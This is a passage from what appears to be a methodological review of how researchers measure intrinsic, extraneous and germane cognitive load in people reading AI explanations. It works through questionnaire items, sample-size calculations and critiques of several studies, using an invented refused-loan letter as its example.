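### How many people a test would need

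None of the four studies shows a true expertise reversal. Ghai and colleagues found a crossover in the opposite direction, and Förster and colleagues found at most a difference in the size of the effect. Cartocci and colleagues had too few participants to rule out either, and Liebherr and colleagues did not test the effect of explanations.

Research on teaching gives some idea of how large a proper test would have to be. Learning and the Brain's article reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations. Learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less support, by 0.428. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, an experiment needs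 about this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If the loan letter had effects of the same size, the formula would require 62 novices and 86 experts with definitions, and the same numbers without, or 296 people altogether. But showing a reversal requires detecting both effects, and the chance of that would be only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Raising it to 80% would require 81 novices and 113 experts per group, or 388 people altogether.

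Testing only whether the two effects differ would take about 144 people, because they differ by 0.933 standard deviations. A significant result would not show that the definitions harmed experts, because it could also occur if the definitions helped experts, but less than they helped other readers.

A few definitions in a letter may well have less effect than a whole method of teaching. If the effects were half as large, the experiment would need four times as many people, about 1,550. Roughly 900 of them would have to be experts, and few researchers could recruit that many loan officers.

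Researchers could instead create experts by giving some participants the relevant knowledge before the experiment, as Förster and colleagues suggest. For the loan letter, they could teach a randomly chosen half of the participants how the lender's software treats debt and missed payments. Everyone would then read the letter, either with or without the sentence explaining that rule. The two halves would have similar knowledge of credit and AI, so researchers could attribute a reversal to knowledge of this system. Random assignment would also avoid the age gap that tends to separate experts from novices. In the air traffic control study, the experts averaged 41 years old and the students 22.

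## Questionnaire items for the three loads

That experiment would also need to measure the loads separately. Readers who have been taught the rule should find the letter's content less demanding than untaught readers do, but they should also find the extra sentence redundant. A rating of total workload could therefore be the same for both groups even though both loads differed.

Most researchers measure load by asking people about it afterwards. The simplest instrument is the single mental effort rating that Fred Paas introduced in 1992. Neither this rating nor the NASA-TLX separates the three loads, but two later questionnaires have items for each one. *Development of an instrument for measuring different types of cognitive load* (Leppink, Paas and colleagues, 2013) contains ten items for statistics lectures, and Klepsch and colleagues wrote a shorter set for any subject.

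| Instrument | Sample item | Answers | What people are rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort rating | "I invested … mental effort" | 9 points, from "very, very low" to "very, very high" | Their total effort |
| NASA-TLX | How mentally demanding the task was | Often 21 steps | Demand from any source |
| Leppink and colleagues, intrinsic | "The topic/topics covered in the activity was/were very complex" | 0 to 10 | The content |
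| Leppink and colleagues, extraneous | "The instructions and/or explanations during the activity were very unclear" | 0 to 10 | The teaching |
| Leppink and colleagues, germane | "The activity really enhanced my understanding of the topic(s) covered" | 0 to 10 | How much they gained |
| Klepsch and colleagues, intrinsic | "This task was very complex" | 1 to 7 | The task |
| Klepsch and colleagues, extraneous | "it was exhausting to find the important information" | 1 to 7 | The search |
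| Klepsch and colleagues, germane | "My point while dealing with the task was to understand everything correct" | 1 to 7 | What they were trying to do |

### One rating for everything

Paas adapted his rating from an older scale of task difficulty and never published its exact wording. Later researchers have used different wordings and scales of five to nine points. Many ask how difficult the task was instead of how much effort people put in. *A Systematic Meta-analysis of the Reliability and Validity of Subjective Cognitive Load Questionnaires* (Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues, 2022) explains that these are different questions, because people may put less effort into something that looks extremely difficult. An applicant who gives up on a confusing letter could truthfully report great difficulty and little effort.

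Leppink and colleagues included the effort rating when they tested their own items on 171 psychology students after a lecture. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer in similar ways. An item's loading shows how strongly it goes with a group, and 0 means not at all. The effort rating had a loading of 0.26 on the intrinsic items, 0.35 on the germane items and 0.00 on the extraneous items. So students who thought the lecturer explained things badly did not report more effort as a result.

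Klepsch and colleagues, by contrast, found that in their tasks with varying extraneous load, untrained raters' answers to the extraneous items correlated with the effort rating at between 0.36 and 0.68. The results may differ because a student can sit through an unclear lecture without trying to follow it, whereas someone with a problem to solve has to deal with the bad layout. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the effort rating would detect a bad layout only in readers who keep trying.

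The NASA-TLX covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Some of these items are awkward for people who are the subject of a decision. A loan applicant may report frustration with the refusal rather than with the letter explaining it, and may think a question about how well they did is about whether they got the loan. Some researchers have reworded the questionnaire to measure the three loads, as Yatani and colleagues suggested for germane load. Klepsch and colleagues complain that the new wordings are not always well documented.

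A shorter alternative is to use one item for each load, as Ahn and colleagues did. But a single item can't show whether people answer consistently, and its wording matters a great deal. Leppink and colleagues tried a question that earlier researchers had used for extraneous load, about how difficult it was to learn from the lecture. It was only loosely related to the other extraneous items (a loading of 0.42), perhaps because some students thought it was about the content. Single items may still be useful. In *Single-item or multiple-item scales*, Krieglstein, Wesenberg and colleagues point out that research on cognitive load had not established which kind is preferable.

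### Ten items about a statistics lecture

Leppink and colleagues first gave their ten items to 56 PhD students, then to 455 bachelor's students in three other lectures. Each time, the answers fell into the three intended groups. The items within each group were also consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer the items of a scale alike, ranged from 0.75 to 0.93.

This doesn't establish that the groups of items measure the three loads. All the extraneous items are criticisms of the teaching and all the germane items are praise for its results, so part of the pattern could come from how much students liked the lecturer. The relationships between the groups also changed from lecture to lecture. The correlation between intrinsic and germane load was 0.33 in one, −0.36 in another and 0.04 in a third. The lectures had different topics and audiences, so it's hard to say why.

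In an experiment closer to the problem of explaining a decision, 58 first-year students each studied the same probability calculation twice, once in six lines of text and once as formulas. Half saw the text first.

| Average rating (0 to 10) | Text, read first | Text, read second | Formulas, read first | Formulas, read second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 5.05 | 4.48 | 5.09 | 4.31 |
| Extraneous | 3.26 | 3.54 | 4.68 | 2.24 |
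| Germane | 3.52 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 4.46 |

The largest change was in the extraneous load of the formulas, which students found much clearer after reading the text. The formulas were identical, so the items measured how well the presentation suited a particular reader rather than a fixed property of the page. Applicants might similarly find the table of points clearer after reading a paragraph about how scoring works. However, the order of the text and formulas made no significant difference to scores on a final test, and students who gave higher germane load ratings after the test had done only slightly better on it.

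A year later, *Effects of pairs of problems and examples on task performance* (Leppink, Paas and colleagues, 2014) modified the questionnaire and added an item about mental effort to each group. According to Krieglstein and colleagues, the added items made the intrinsic and extraneous scales more reliable, but not the germane scale. Leppink and colleagues took their findings as support for the revised account of germane load.

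### Trained and untrained raters

Klepsch and colleagues tested whether people could rate the loads better if they knew what the loads were. They divided 97 German students into two groups. One group had a 30-minute lesson on cognitive load theory and then rated "ICL", "ECL" and "GCL" directly, with a booklet of definitions available. The other group had no lesson and answered seven items written in ordinary language. Both groups rated 24 tasks or imagined situations, each designed to be high or low in one load. For example, students worked out the day of the week from a simple or convoluted clue for intrinsic load, and imagined a teacher who paused every 20 minutes so that the class could think of examples for germane load.

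| Average rating (1 to 7) | Untrained, low-load tasks | Untrained, high-load tasks | Trained, low-load tasks | Trained, high-load tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 4.08 | 1.74 | 4.52 |
| Extraneous | 2.79 | 4.34 | 3.02 | 5.05 |
| Germane | 4.68 | 4.88 | 2.57 | 5.15 |

Both groups could tell high from low intrinsic and extraneous load, but only the trained raters could do so for germane load. The difference in untrained raters' germane load ratings was not significant (p = 0.84). It was probably even smaller than the table shows, because the 4.88 looks like a misprint. The paper gives the same figure as the average for both groups together, and its significance tests fit a value of about 4.63. If the correct value is about 4.63, untrained raters gave the tasks meant to encourage effort a slightly lower rating than the other tasks.

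The original germane items were "I had to highly engage myself" and "I had to think intensively what things meant". Someone struggling with a badly written letter could agree with both. Untrained raters also gave rather similar answers to all seven items (alpha = 0.86 across the three loads), which suggests that a general impression of difficulty influenced all their answers.

The trained raters' success is less impressive because their lesson had covered how to vary each load, sometimes with the same design principles that the researchers used in the tasks. A student who had just learned that prompts raise germane load could have seen a prompt and given a high rating without feeling any extra effort. It would also be strange to train loan applicants this way, since they would learn to read the letter as a designer would.

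The researchers then wrote nine new germane items, tried them on 27 people and kept three. They tested the revised questionnaire on 17 online tasks, with 65 to 95 students per task. This time every task combined a high or low level of each of the three loads, as real material does. One task might teach easy Swedish words amid distracting text, while another might teach hard words and ask students to invent a memory aid.

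| | Low-load tasks | High-load tasks | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 3.24 | 3.82 | 0.73 |
| Extraneous | 3.27 | 4.13 | 0.94 |
| Germane | 3.44 | 3.75 | 0.35 |

All three differences were significant. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen student's average for the high-load tasks would be higher than another student's average for the low-load tasks about 75% of the time for extraneous load, 70% for intrinsic load and 60% for germane load. Chance would give 50%. The difference in intrinsic ratings was much smaller than in the first study, where it was over two points. This may be because the tasks were different, or because people find it harder to judge one load when the others vary too.

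The germane result comes from only two of the three new items. The third was about whether the task contained elements that helped people understand it, and including it lowered the scale's alpha from 0.85 to 0.67. Klepsch and colleagues recommend this item mainly for material that includes prompts or similar help.

They also compared several ways of grouping the answers. One had a separate factor for each load. Another, based on the revised theory, put the intrinsic and germane items under one broad factor, with a small extra factor for the intrinsic items alone. The three-load version scored better on the Akaike information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against complexity (845 against 862, where lower is better). The alternative fit the data slightly more closely but scored worse because it used 34 more parameters. This is weak evidence about how working memory operates, because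 separate questions about difficulty and effort can produce separate factors even if both draw on the same resource.

The participants were psychology or computer science students who did short exercises, and none of them had to understand a decision about themselves.

### The scales in 67 experiments

Krieglstein and colleagues combined results for four questionnaires, including the two described above, from 67 experiments on multimedia learning with 7,413 participants. The questionnaires were generally reliable, with an average alpha of 0.82 for intrinsic load, 0.77 for extraneous and 0.86 for germane, but it is less clear whether they measure what they are meant to.

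| Average correlation | Leppink and colleagues (2013 items) | Klepsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic with extraneous | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Intrinsic with germane | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| Extraneous with germane | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Intrinsic with prior knowledge | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Intrinsic with transfer test | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Extraneous with transfer test | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| Germane with transfer test | 0.17 | 0.22 |

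A transfer test requires people to apply what they learned to something new, as the question about a clean payment record does. The correlations with test results are in the direction the theory predicts, but small. Even at the largest, −0.26, extraneous ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in scores. A low extraneous rating therefore cannot replace a test of whether applicants understood the letter.

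People who rated the content as more complex also tended to rate the presentation as worse. Two quantities can rise together and still be additive, so this correlation doesn't conflict with the claim that the loads are additive, although Krieglstein and colleagues think it does. The correlation may mean that people can't tell the two loads apart, which Krieglstein and colleagues also consider. Complex content may also be harder to present well.

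Another of the four questionnaires, which Tessa Eysink and colleagues published in 2009, shows how much wording matters. For every item on the three loads, people rate how "easy or difficult" something was. Scores for the three loads correlated with one another at between 0.51 and 0.60. People who scored higher on germane load did worse on tests, so they had probably reported difficulty rather than useful effort.

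The meta-analysis supports using nine-point answers as a compromise between the three scales. Its results are of limited use for applicants in general, because the average participant was about 20 years old.

### Rewording the items for a refused loan

Researchers regularly adapt such scales to new settings. *Recent Approaches for Assessing Cognitive Load From a Validity Perspective* (Krell, Xu, Rey and colleagues, 2022) introduces a collection that includes a questionnaire for physical and online lectures. The version below adapts Klepsch and colleagues' items to the loan letter. The ratings come from an invented applicant who received the five-colour bar chart with its key at the bottom of the page.

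| Load | Original item | Version for the letter | Rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | "many things needed to be kept in mind simultaneously" | To see why the lender refused the loan, I had to keep many things in mind at once. | 3 |
| Intrinsic | "This task was very complex" | The reasons for the refusal were very complex. | 2 |
| Extraneous | "it was exhausting to find the important information" | It was exhausting to find the important information in the letter. | 6 |
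| Extraneous | "The design of this task was very inconvenient for learning" | The layout of the letter made it hard to see why the lender refused the loan. | 6 |
| Extraneous | "it was difficult to recognize and link the crucial information" | It was difficult to pick out the key facts in the letter and connect them. | 5 |
| Germane | Making an effort to understand the overall context, not only details | I tried to understand how the reasons fitted together, not just each one separately. | 6 |
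| Germane | "to understand everything correct" | My aim was to understand the whole letter correctly. | 5 |

Averaging the items gives 2.5 for intrinsic load, 5.67 for extraneous load and 5.5 for germane load. This applicant apparently found the reasons simple and the letter hard to use, and tried to understand it anyway. The designer should probably label the bars before removing any of the reasons. If the intrinsic score had been 6 and the extraneous score 2, labelling the bars would achieve little, and the designer would do better to introduce the facts gradually or explain some of them beforehand.

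One person's scores are imprecise, however. A common estimate of the error in a score is:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − alpha)

The average alpha for this extraneous scale in the meta-analysis was 0.80. If applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error would be about 0.67, so a score of 5.67 would have a margin of about 1.3 points either way. The gap between this applicant's extraneous and intrinsic scores is too large for measurement error to explain, but a gap of one point would not be. There is also no established cutoff for a high score. The scores are most useful for comparing groups of people who read different versions of the letter.

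Some of the rewording changes what the items mean. The original layout item is about "learning", which has no obvious counterpart for someone who has just been refused a loan. The version above replaces it with seeing why the lender refused, but it could equally have used deciding what to do next or remembering how the lender treats debt. This choice could determine which letter does better, because a letter containing only the counterfactual might do well on deciding what to do and badly on seeing why. The original wording is better suited to a loan officer who reads explanations every day and does have something to learn.

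The item "This task was very complex" is also hard to adapt. If it became "The letter was very complex", applicants could agree because of the colours and the key, and the intrinsic score would include extraneous load. Referring to "the reasons" instead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people know the reasons only through the letter. The item about connecting key facts has the opposite problem. If the penalty for missed payments depends on debt, the facts are difficult to connect in any layout, so the extraneous score would include intrinsic load.

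The English translation changed one of the germane load items. The German original contrasts trying to remember individual things with trying to understand how everything fits together. The English version contrasts understanding details with understanding the "overall context", which a loan applicant might take to mean the economy or the bank's lending policy. Anyone using the items with applicants should first ask a few of them to explain each item in their own words.

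### Asking about effort or about understanding

Leppink and colleagues' germane items measure how much people think the activity improved their understanding, not how much effort they made. Someone who read "Missed payments −7" as seven missed payments and thought no more about it would give a high rating to an item adapted for the letter, such as "This letter really improved my understanding of the decision", while someone who worked hard and realised that they still couldn't see why a clean record wouldn't have helped would give it a low rating.

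The items of Klepsch and colleagues come closer to measuring effort, but they measure what people intended as much as what they did. Most applicants would say they wanted to understand a letter about their own money. Others might honestly disagree because they only wanted to know whether to reapply, even if finding that out took a lot of effort.

Perceived effort also influences how well people think they have understood. The meta-analysis *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024) found that learners who felt they were making more effort were less confident in what they had learned. This may be why slider users in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment rated their understanding lower than other participants with similar test scores. Asking about effort just before asking about understanding could strengthen the effect.

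### Can readers separate the content from the presentation?

Applicants usually see only one letter, so to rate its layout they have to imagine the same reasons laid out better, which is hard for someone new to credit scoring. Krieglstein and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people's ability to distinguish intrinsic from extraneous load depended on how much they knew about the subject. So the readers whose difficulties matter most to a designer may be the least able to identify what causes them.

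Klepsch and colleagues describe an experiment with piano learners that shows how intrinsic and extraneous load can be hard to tell apart. One system projected the notes onto the piano keys so that learners didn't have to look back and forth. Compared with sheet music, it lowered ratings of extraneous load, as one would expect, but also ratings of intrinsic load. Perhaps the learners couldn't separate the piece from its notation. Or perhaps they were right to treat the notation as part of the task, since a beginner with sheet music has to learn it as well as the piece.

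It would help to show some applicants two layouts of the same letter before they rate either, so that they have a basis for comparison. However, they would already know the reasons when they reached the second layout. The statistics students found the formulas much clearer when they had already read the text, so half of these applicants should see the layouts in the opposite order.

### Ratings given afterwards

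People normally rate their load after they have finished, when they may not remember it accurately. Klepsch and colleagues cite research in which a single rating at the end was generally higher than the average of several ratings given along the way. *The distorting influence of primacy effects* (Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues, 2025) examines how what people encounter first can also distort ratings. A letter refusing a loan usually gives the refusal first, and disappointment could raise every rating, including those for the layout.

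The timing of a comprehension test may also affect the ratings. If applicants take the test first, struggling with a question may make them rate the letter as more difficult. If they rate the letter first, the ratings may miss difficulties that they notice only when they try to use the information. Several short ratings during reading would reduce the reliance on memory, and Klepsch and colleagues suggest them for longer material, but they would interrupt anyone reading a one-page letter. A researcher could randomize the order of the test and questionnaire and check whether it makes a difference.

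### Inferring the load from the result

Some researchers infer the kind of load from a single effort rating and a test score. Suppose applicants rate the effort of reading the letter at 8 out of 9, and only 30% of them answer the question about missed payments correctly. These figures don't show whether the layout or the content is to blame. Combining effort and performance in a formula for mental efficiency doesn't show this either.

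The inference is circular, because the test score determines the label that is supposed to explain it. Separate ratings can avoid this circularity if the researchers predict which load will change before they see the scores.

The same problem can arise less obviously when researchers choose items. Leppink and colleagues became doubtful about their germane items partly because the answers didn't correlate with learning. If researchers keep only the germane items that correlate with learning, they can't use those items to show that germane load improves learning.

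Klepsch and colleagues argue that effort doesn't always improve learning. They cite an experiment by Tina Seufert and others that made texts harder to read by changing how they were printed. People reported more engagement as legibility fell, and slight or moderate difficulty could help them learn. With the least legible text, they remained engaged but learned less and reported high extraneous load. An item that measures effort properly should allow for high effort alongside poorer learning.

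### What reaction times, eyes and brain activity add

Researchers can also measure load without asking about it. In a dual-task experiment, people do a simple task while they read, such as pressing a button at a signal or tapping a foot to a steady rhythm. If the reading takes up more working memory, their responses should become slower or their tapping less regular. This method records load continuously and doesn't depend on readers' memory or self-knowledge. However, the second task adds load of its own and may disturb people with a small working memory more than others.

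The method still wouldn't identify which kind of load an applicant was under while reading the loan letter, because all three could disturb the rhythm of their tapping in the same way. The tapping could become irregular because they are searching for the key (extraneous load), because the penalty for missed payments depends on debt (intrinsic load), or because they have started to work out the allowance of 8 points (germane load).

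Bodily measures have the same limitation. Researchers have used heart rate, pupil size, hormone levels and brain activity, including the brain-wave index from the air traffic control study. These measures can show that load rose at a particular moment, but not why. Stress about being refused a loan, for example, might also widen a reader's pupils. Kosch, Karolus and colleagues, in *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction*, see a need for a systematic way to choose among the available measures.

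Recording where people look reveals more about the source of a problem. If applicants keep looking back and forth between the bars and the key, split attention is a likely cause. But someone who looks back and forth between debt and missed payments may be lost, or may be comparing them to understand the decision.

These measures are more useful when the experiment's design separates the loads. Suppose two groups read letters that differ only in whether the names are beside the bars or in a key. If the group with the key taps less regularly, the difference must come from the layout. The effect could still be partly indirect, since a confusing chart may lead some people to try harder and others to give up. The researchers would need the germane items, despite their faults, to find out whether people had tried.

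## Studies that rate the three loads separately

Almost no studies have asked readers of AI explanations to rate the three loads separately. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts twenty papers that evaluated cognitive load, only five of which used the standard NASA-TLX. A broader survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), describes studies that asked about mental demand, effort or overall workload. Yatani and colleagues note that research on human-computer interaction has no standard way of measuring load. No study of explained decisions appears to have used the full scale by Leppink and colleagues or the one by Klepsch and colleagues. A survey by Ahn and colleagues comes closest, with one question for each load.

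### Six explanations of one decision

Ahn and colleagues analysed answers from 698 people in the United States, recruited online in 2022. Each person read one of six scenarios in which an AI system had reached a result about somebody: a refused loan, a driving app's forecast of a late arrival, good or bad medical news, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. Each participant then compared six explanations of that result.

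| Explanation | What it compares the person with | Causes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | All |
| Counterfactual | Themselves in a hypothetical situation | Few |
| Contrast with another person | Someone who got the opposite result | Few |
| Contrast with the past | Themselves when they got the opposite result | Few |
| Brief similar case | Someone who got the same result | Few |
| Full similar case | Someone who got the same result | All |

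For the invented loan applicant, the complete explanation would go through all five factors and the counterfactual would mention only debt.

| Load | Question | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | "How difficult is the information covered in the explanations overall for you to understand?" | The information was manageable |
| Extraneous | How difficult it was "to distinguish important and unimportant information for your decision-making" | It was easy to pick out what mattered |
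| Germane | "How did each explanation enhance your understanding of why you were given the decision?" | The explanation helped a lot |

Ahn and colleagues reverse-scored the answers about difficulty so that a high score is always good. A low extraneous score therefore means a high extraneous load.

It is also unclear whether people ranked the explanations or rated each one. The methods section describes rankings that the researchers converted into "relative ratings", but according to the appendix, all the load questions used a five-point scale. If people ranked the explanations, the scores show only which of the six was hardest to sort through, and all six could have been easy.

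People found it harder to pick out what mattered in the complete explanation than in four of the other five (p < 0.001). The exception was presumably the full similar case, which also covered every cause and scored badly. But people rated the complete explanation highest on the germane question, about how well each explanation helped them understand why the system had reached its decision. They rated the counterfactual second lowest on that question, although they could easily see what mattered in it.

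The written comments fit this pattern. Some people liked the complete explanation because it let them "form a big picture", while others liked the shorter ones for giving "the most exact and particular reason".

The differences could be small despite the low p-values. With 698 people each comparing the same explanations, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation would be enough for p < 0.001.

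The result is compatible with cognitive load theory. A presentation that is hard to sort through takes up working memory, but under the theory this reduces understanding only when the total load is near the limit. The average intrinsic score was above 3.5 out of 5 in every scenario, so people apparently found the content manageable and had enough working memory left to sort through the complete explanation and still understand the decision. The study therefore can't show what would happen to a reader close to the limit.

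A simpler reason is that the complete explanation contained more of the answer. But more information wasn't enough by itself, since the full similar case also covered every cause and scored lower on the germane question. Perhaps people had trouble seeing how a stranger's file related to their own. Some also disliked the idea: 14 people wrote that they didn't want the system to compare them with others, and 13 didn't want any comparison.

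### What the three questions could pick up

Ahn and colleagues asked people to rate intrinsic load only once for all six explanations, because they reasoned that the difficulty of the content depends on the scenario, while the other two loads depend on the kind of explanation. But the explanations differed in content as well as presentation. The complete explanation had more causes to consider than the counterfactual, and people could not report any resulting difference in intrinsic load with a single rating.

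Any difference in content could therefore show up only in the extraneous scores. A counterfactual about debt contains hardly anything unimportant, so a reader can easily pick out what matters even if the writing is bad. Its good score may come from what it omits. An explanation that covers everything can also make what matters easy to pick out. The table of points includes length of credit history, but the −1 beside it makes it obvious that this factor hardly matters.

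The wording of the extraneous load question is also a problem, because it refers to "your decision-making" when the people in these scenarios mostly receive decisions. A refused applicant might take it to mean deciding whether to reapply, in which case a counterfactual explanation would score well because it gives them something to change. Someone who took it to mean the lender's decision could answer differently.

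A repeat of the study could ask the intrinsic load question about each explanation and include two explanations with identical causes. If those two had the same intrinsic scores but different extraneous scores, presentation would be the likely reason for the difference.

### Why the germane score predicted everything

Ahn and colleagues also fitted path models, which estimate how strongly one answer predicts another, either directly or through a third. For each kind of explanation, the models predicted whether a person would rank it in the top two for being understandable, useful, trustworthy and sufficiently detailed, and for overall preference. Germane load was the strongest factor and directly predicted all five.

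For "understandable", this is close to circular because the two ratings measure nearly the same thing. The germane question asks how far an explanation enhanced people's understanding of why they "were given the decision", and the study defines understandability as "helping understand why the decision was made".

The links with trust and usefulness are less circular, because a person can understand an explanation and still distrust it. But someone who likes an explanation may rate it favorably on every question. The germane load question also measures benefit rather than effort, a weakness it shares with Leppink and colleagues' items. The model is therefore not evidence that working harder to understand an explanation makes people value it more.

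The intrinsic scores could have provided a better test of the theory, which predicts that people who find the content difficult will prefer explanations that cover less of it. In the models, people with higher intrinsic scores had a slightly stronger preference for the counterfactual (a standardised coefficient of 0.06) and a slightly weaker one for the full similar case (−0.11). These results fit the theory if a high score means difficult content. But when the researchers report the averages, a high score means manageable content, and under that scoring the results are the opposite of what the theory predicts.

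The discussion section suggests the first meaning, since it describes intrinsic load as higher in the medical scenarios, where people also felt less able to make sense of the information. The researchers may have scored the question one way for the averages and another for the models, but they don't mention this.

The finding on prior knowledge has a similar problem. Ahn and colleagues write that people who felt they had the necessary knowledge valued counterfactuals more, but the coefficients they give are negative (−0.09 for "understandable" and −0.07 for "sufficiently detailed"). Taken at face value, they mean that people who felt *less* knowledgeable valued counterfactuals more. That would make sense if those people needed a less demanding explanation, but with six explanations, five outcomes each and many possible predictors, a few coefficients of this size could easily be chance.

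### The loan scenario

Only about a sixth of the participants (some 116 people) read about the refused loan. They liked the complete explanation less than people in the other scenarios did, and preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with another person. Ahn and colleagues suggest that these explanations are useful when the outcome is a win or a loss. A refused applicant wants to know what would have got the loan approved.

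The choice of facts may have mattered as much as the form. The counterfactual told the applicant that they could have had the loan if they had been employed with an income above a certain amount. In their comments on this scenario, people often brought up employment and income, with 17 mentions of each, as the things that obviously decide a loan. One wrote that "not being employed is the most critical problem". A counterfactual about length of credit history might have been much less popular. (The applicant in the scenario was retired, so the popular explanation wasn't especially practical advice.)

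This result also concerns preferences. Ahn and colleagues don't claim that the counterfactual lowered load for people reading about the loan, and they didn't test whether anyone understood the refusal. They acknowledge that what people think they understood may not match what they did understand, and recommend that future studies measure accuracy and speed.

A test could easily rank the explanations in a different order from the preferences. In the invented case, a question about how far debt would have to fall favours the counterfactual, and the question about a clean payment record favours the table. A researcher who used only one of these questions would largely determine which explanation scored better.

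### Singing lessons with explained scores

Sun, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Can explainable AI scaffolding reduce cognitive load and enhance embodied expression?*, report a much larger effect on extraneous load. They followed 64 conservatory students learning to sing in Italian, French and German. For 16 weeks, the students practised three times a week with an AI system that assessed their singing.

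Half of the singers also got explanations. A SHAP chart showed how much pronunciation, pitch, rhythm, timbre and expression had contributed to the score, and a text or a comparison recording explained each error. One singer read that they had opened their lips to an angle of 28° when the target was 18–22°, with a suggestion to narrow the opening. The control group learned only whether they had sung something correctly, and could listen to a demonstration.

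| | With explanations, start | With explanations, week 16 | Controls, start | Controls, week 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 23.6 | 21.8 | 24.1 | 23.7 |
| Extraneous | 28.4 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 22.6 |
| Germane | 16.4 | 18.9 | 17.1 | 15.3 |

Extraneous load fell by 41.2% in the group with explanations and by 18.7% in the group without them. Intrinsic load barely changed, and germane load rose only in the group with explanations, a pattern that closely fits cognitive load theory.

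However, the students filled in a version of the NASA-TLX rather than rating the three loads directly. Two experts later assigned mental demand and time pressure to intrinsic load, effort and frustration to extraneous load, and self-efficacy (how capable the students felt) to germane load.

Yatani and colleagues suggest a modified NASA-TLX in which effort measures *germane* load instead. Under that scheme, some of the fall that Sun and colleagues attribute to better presentation would count as students trying less hard. Frustration is also a questionable measure of presentation. It fell by 44.7% in the group with explanations, but singers also become less frustrated when they sing better. Students who feel capable may also make less effort than those who don't.

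The students also answered six questions based on the scale of Leppink and colleagues. Sun and colleagues report that these answers correlated with the converted NASA-TLX scores at 0.68 to 0.76, which gives the conversion some support. They don't report the scores from the six questions, which would have been a more direct measure. One question asked whether the explanations in that session were "clear and easy to understand", and it is unclear how the control group, who had no explanations, were supposed to answer it.

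Several of the numbers are also difficult to reconcile:

- At the start, the three loads in the group with explanations add up exactly to the total of 68.4. At week 16 they add up to 57.4, but the reported total is 41.8. Counting the rise in germane load as a fall, in case the total treats confidence that way, still gives 52.4.
- Mental demand in that group fell from 75.3 to 54.7 by week 8. Since it is half of the intrinsic measure, the nearly constant intrinsic score makes sense only if time pressure rose or mental demand climbed back.
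- A table of results for week 8 includes scores for learning German, which the students didn't begin until week 11.

The check on whether students knew which system they had gave an even stranger result. Only 43.8% of those who had received explanations described their system as giving detailed feedback with explanations. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the students' expectations didn't influence the results. But if most of these students hadn't noticed the explanations, it is hard to see how the explanations could have had such a large effect.

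The effect on total load was very large, at 2.36 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen student who received explanations would report less load than a randomly chosen control student about 95% of the time. The researchers attribute the size of the effect partly to the intensive practice and the students' similar backgrounds. They allocated students by voice type and year instead of fully at random, but the two groups began with similar scores.

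The system may still have helped. Three experts who didn't know which group each student was in rated the quality of the students' expression, such as posture and gesture. Ratings rose by 45.0% for students who received explanations and 25.3% for those who didn't. Students who opened explanations in fewer than 40% of sessions improved by 28.6%, about as much as the controls. This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the larger gain, because students chose how often to look and this subgroup had only ten students.

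Even if every figure were right, the result would be weak evidence about how people read an explanation of a refused loan. The singers who got explanations were coached after each of 48 attempts. They could immediately try a change, such as narrowing their lips, and hear whether it worked. A loan applicant reads one letter about a decision that has already been made. The explanations were also part of the teaching, so the control group got less teaching. The load scores describe the whole practice session, so they should fall as the singing gets easier, whether or not the explanations are easy to read.

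AI feedback doesn't reliably lower extraneous load, even in teaching. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis of training in simulated surgery, found that extraneous load was slightly higher with AI tutoring than with human experts, by 0.23 units (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.41). Germane load was lower by 0.05, and intrinsic load did not differ significantly. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a human expert is a tougher comparison than a system that only marks notes right or wrong.

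### Separate ratings in neighbouring research

Researchers in education measure the loads separately much more often. *Generative AI and cognitive load in education* reviews 16 studies that measured extraneous load separately. Seven found that it was lower with generative AI, one found that it was higher, three found no difference, and one found a curved relationship. The other four did not report such a comparison. Another 22 studies reported only an overall load score. The review keeps their results separate because a fall in overall load could come from any of the three loads.

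Separate ratings are useful only if the questions fit the task. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), a study of note-taking with different amounts of AI help, one of the items for extraneous load was "Reading AI-generated notes required significant effort." Notes can be hard to read because the AI wrote them badly or because the subject is hard, so the item could easily measure intrinsic load too.

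*Embedded vs. Situated*, an augmented-reality study of facial training, measured extraneous load with three items from the questionnaire of Klepsch and colleagues. Total scores could range from 3 to 21. They averaged 6.50 for feedback placed on the person's own face and 11.42 for a bar chart, a difference of more than 1.5 points per item on a seven-point scale. However, the study used these items for extraneous load only, and its participants were trying to move muscles, not to understand a decision.

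*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studies people who made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice. It draws on cognitive load theory but treats the effort of reconciling the advice with one's own judgment as a single "cognitive burden" instead of separating the loads.

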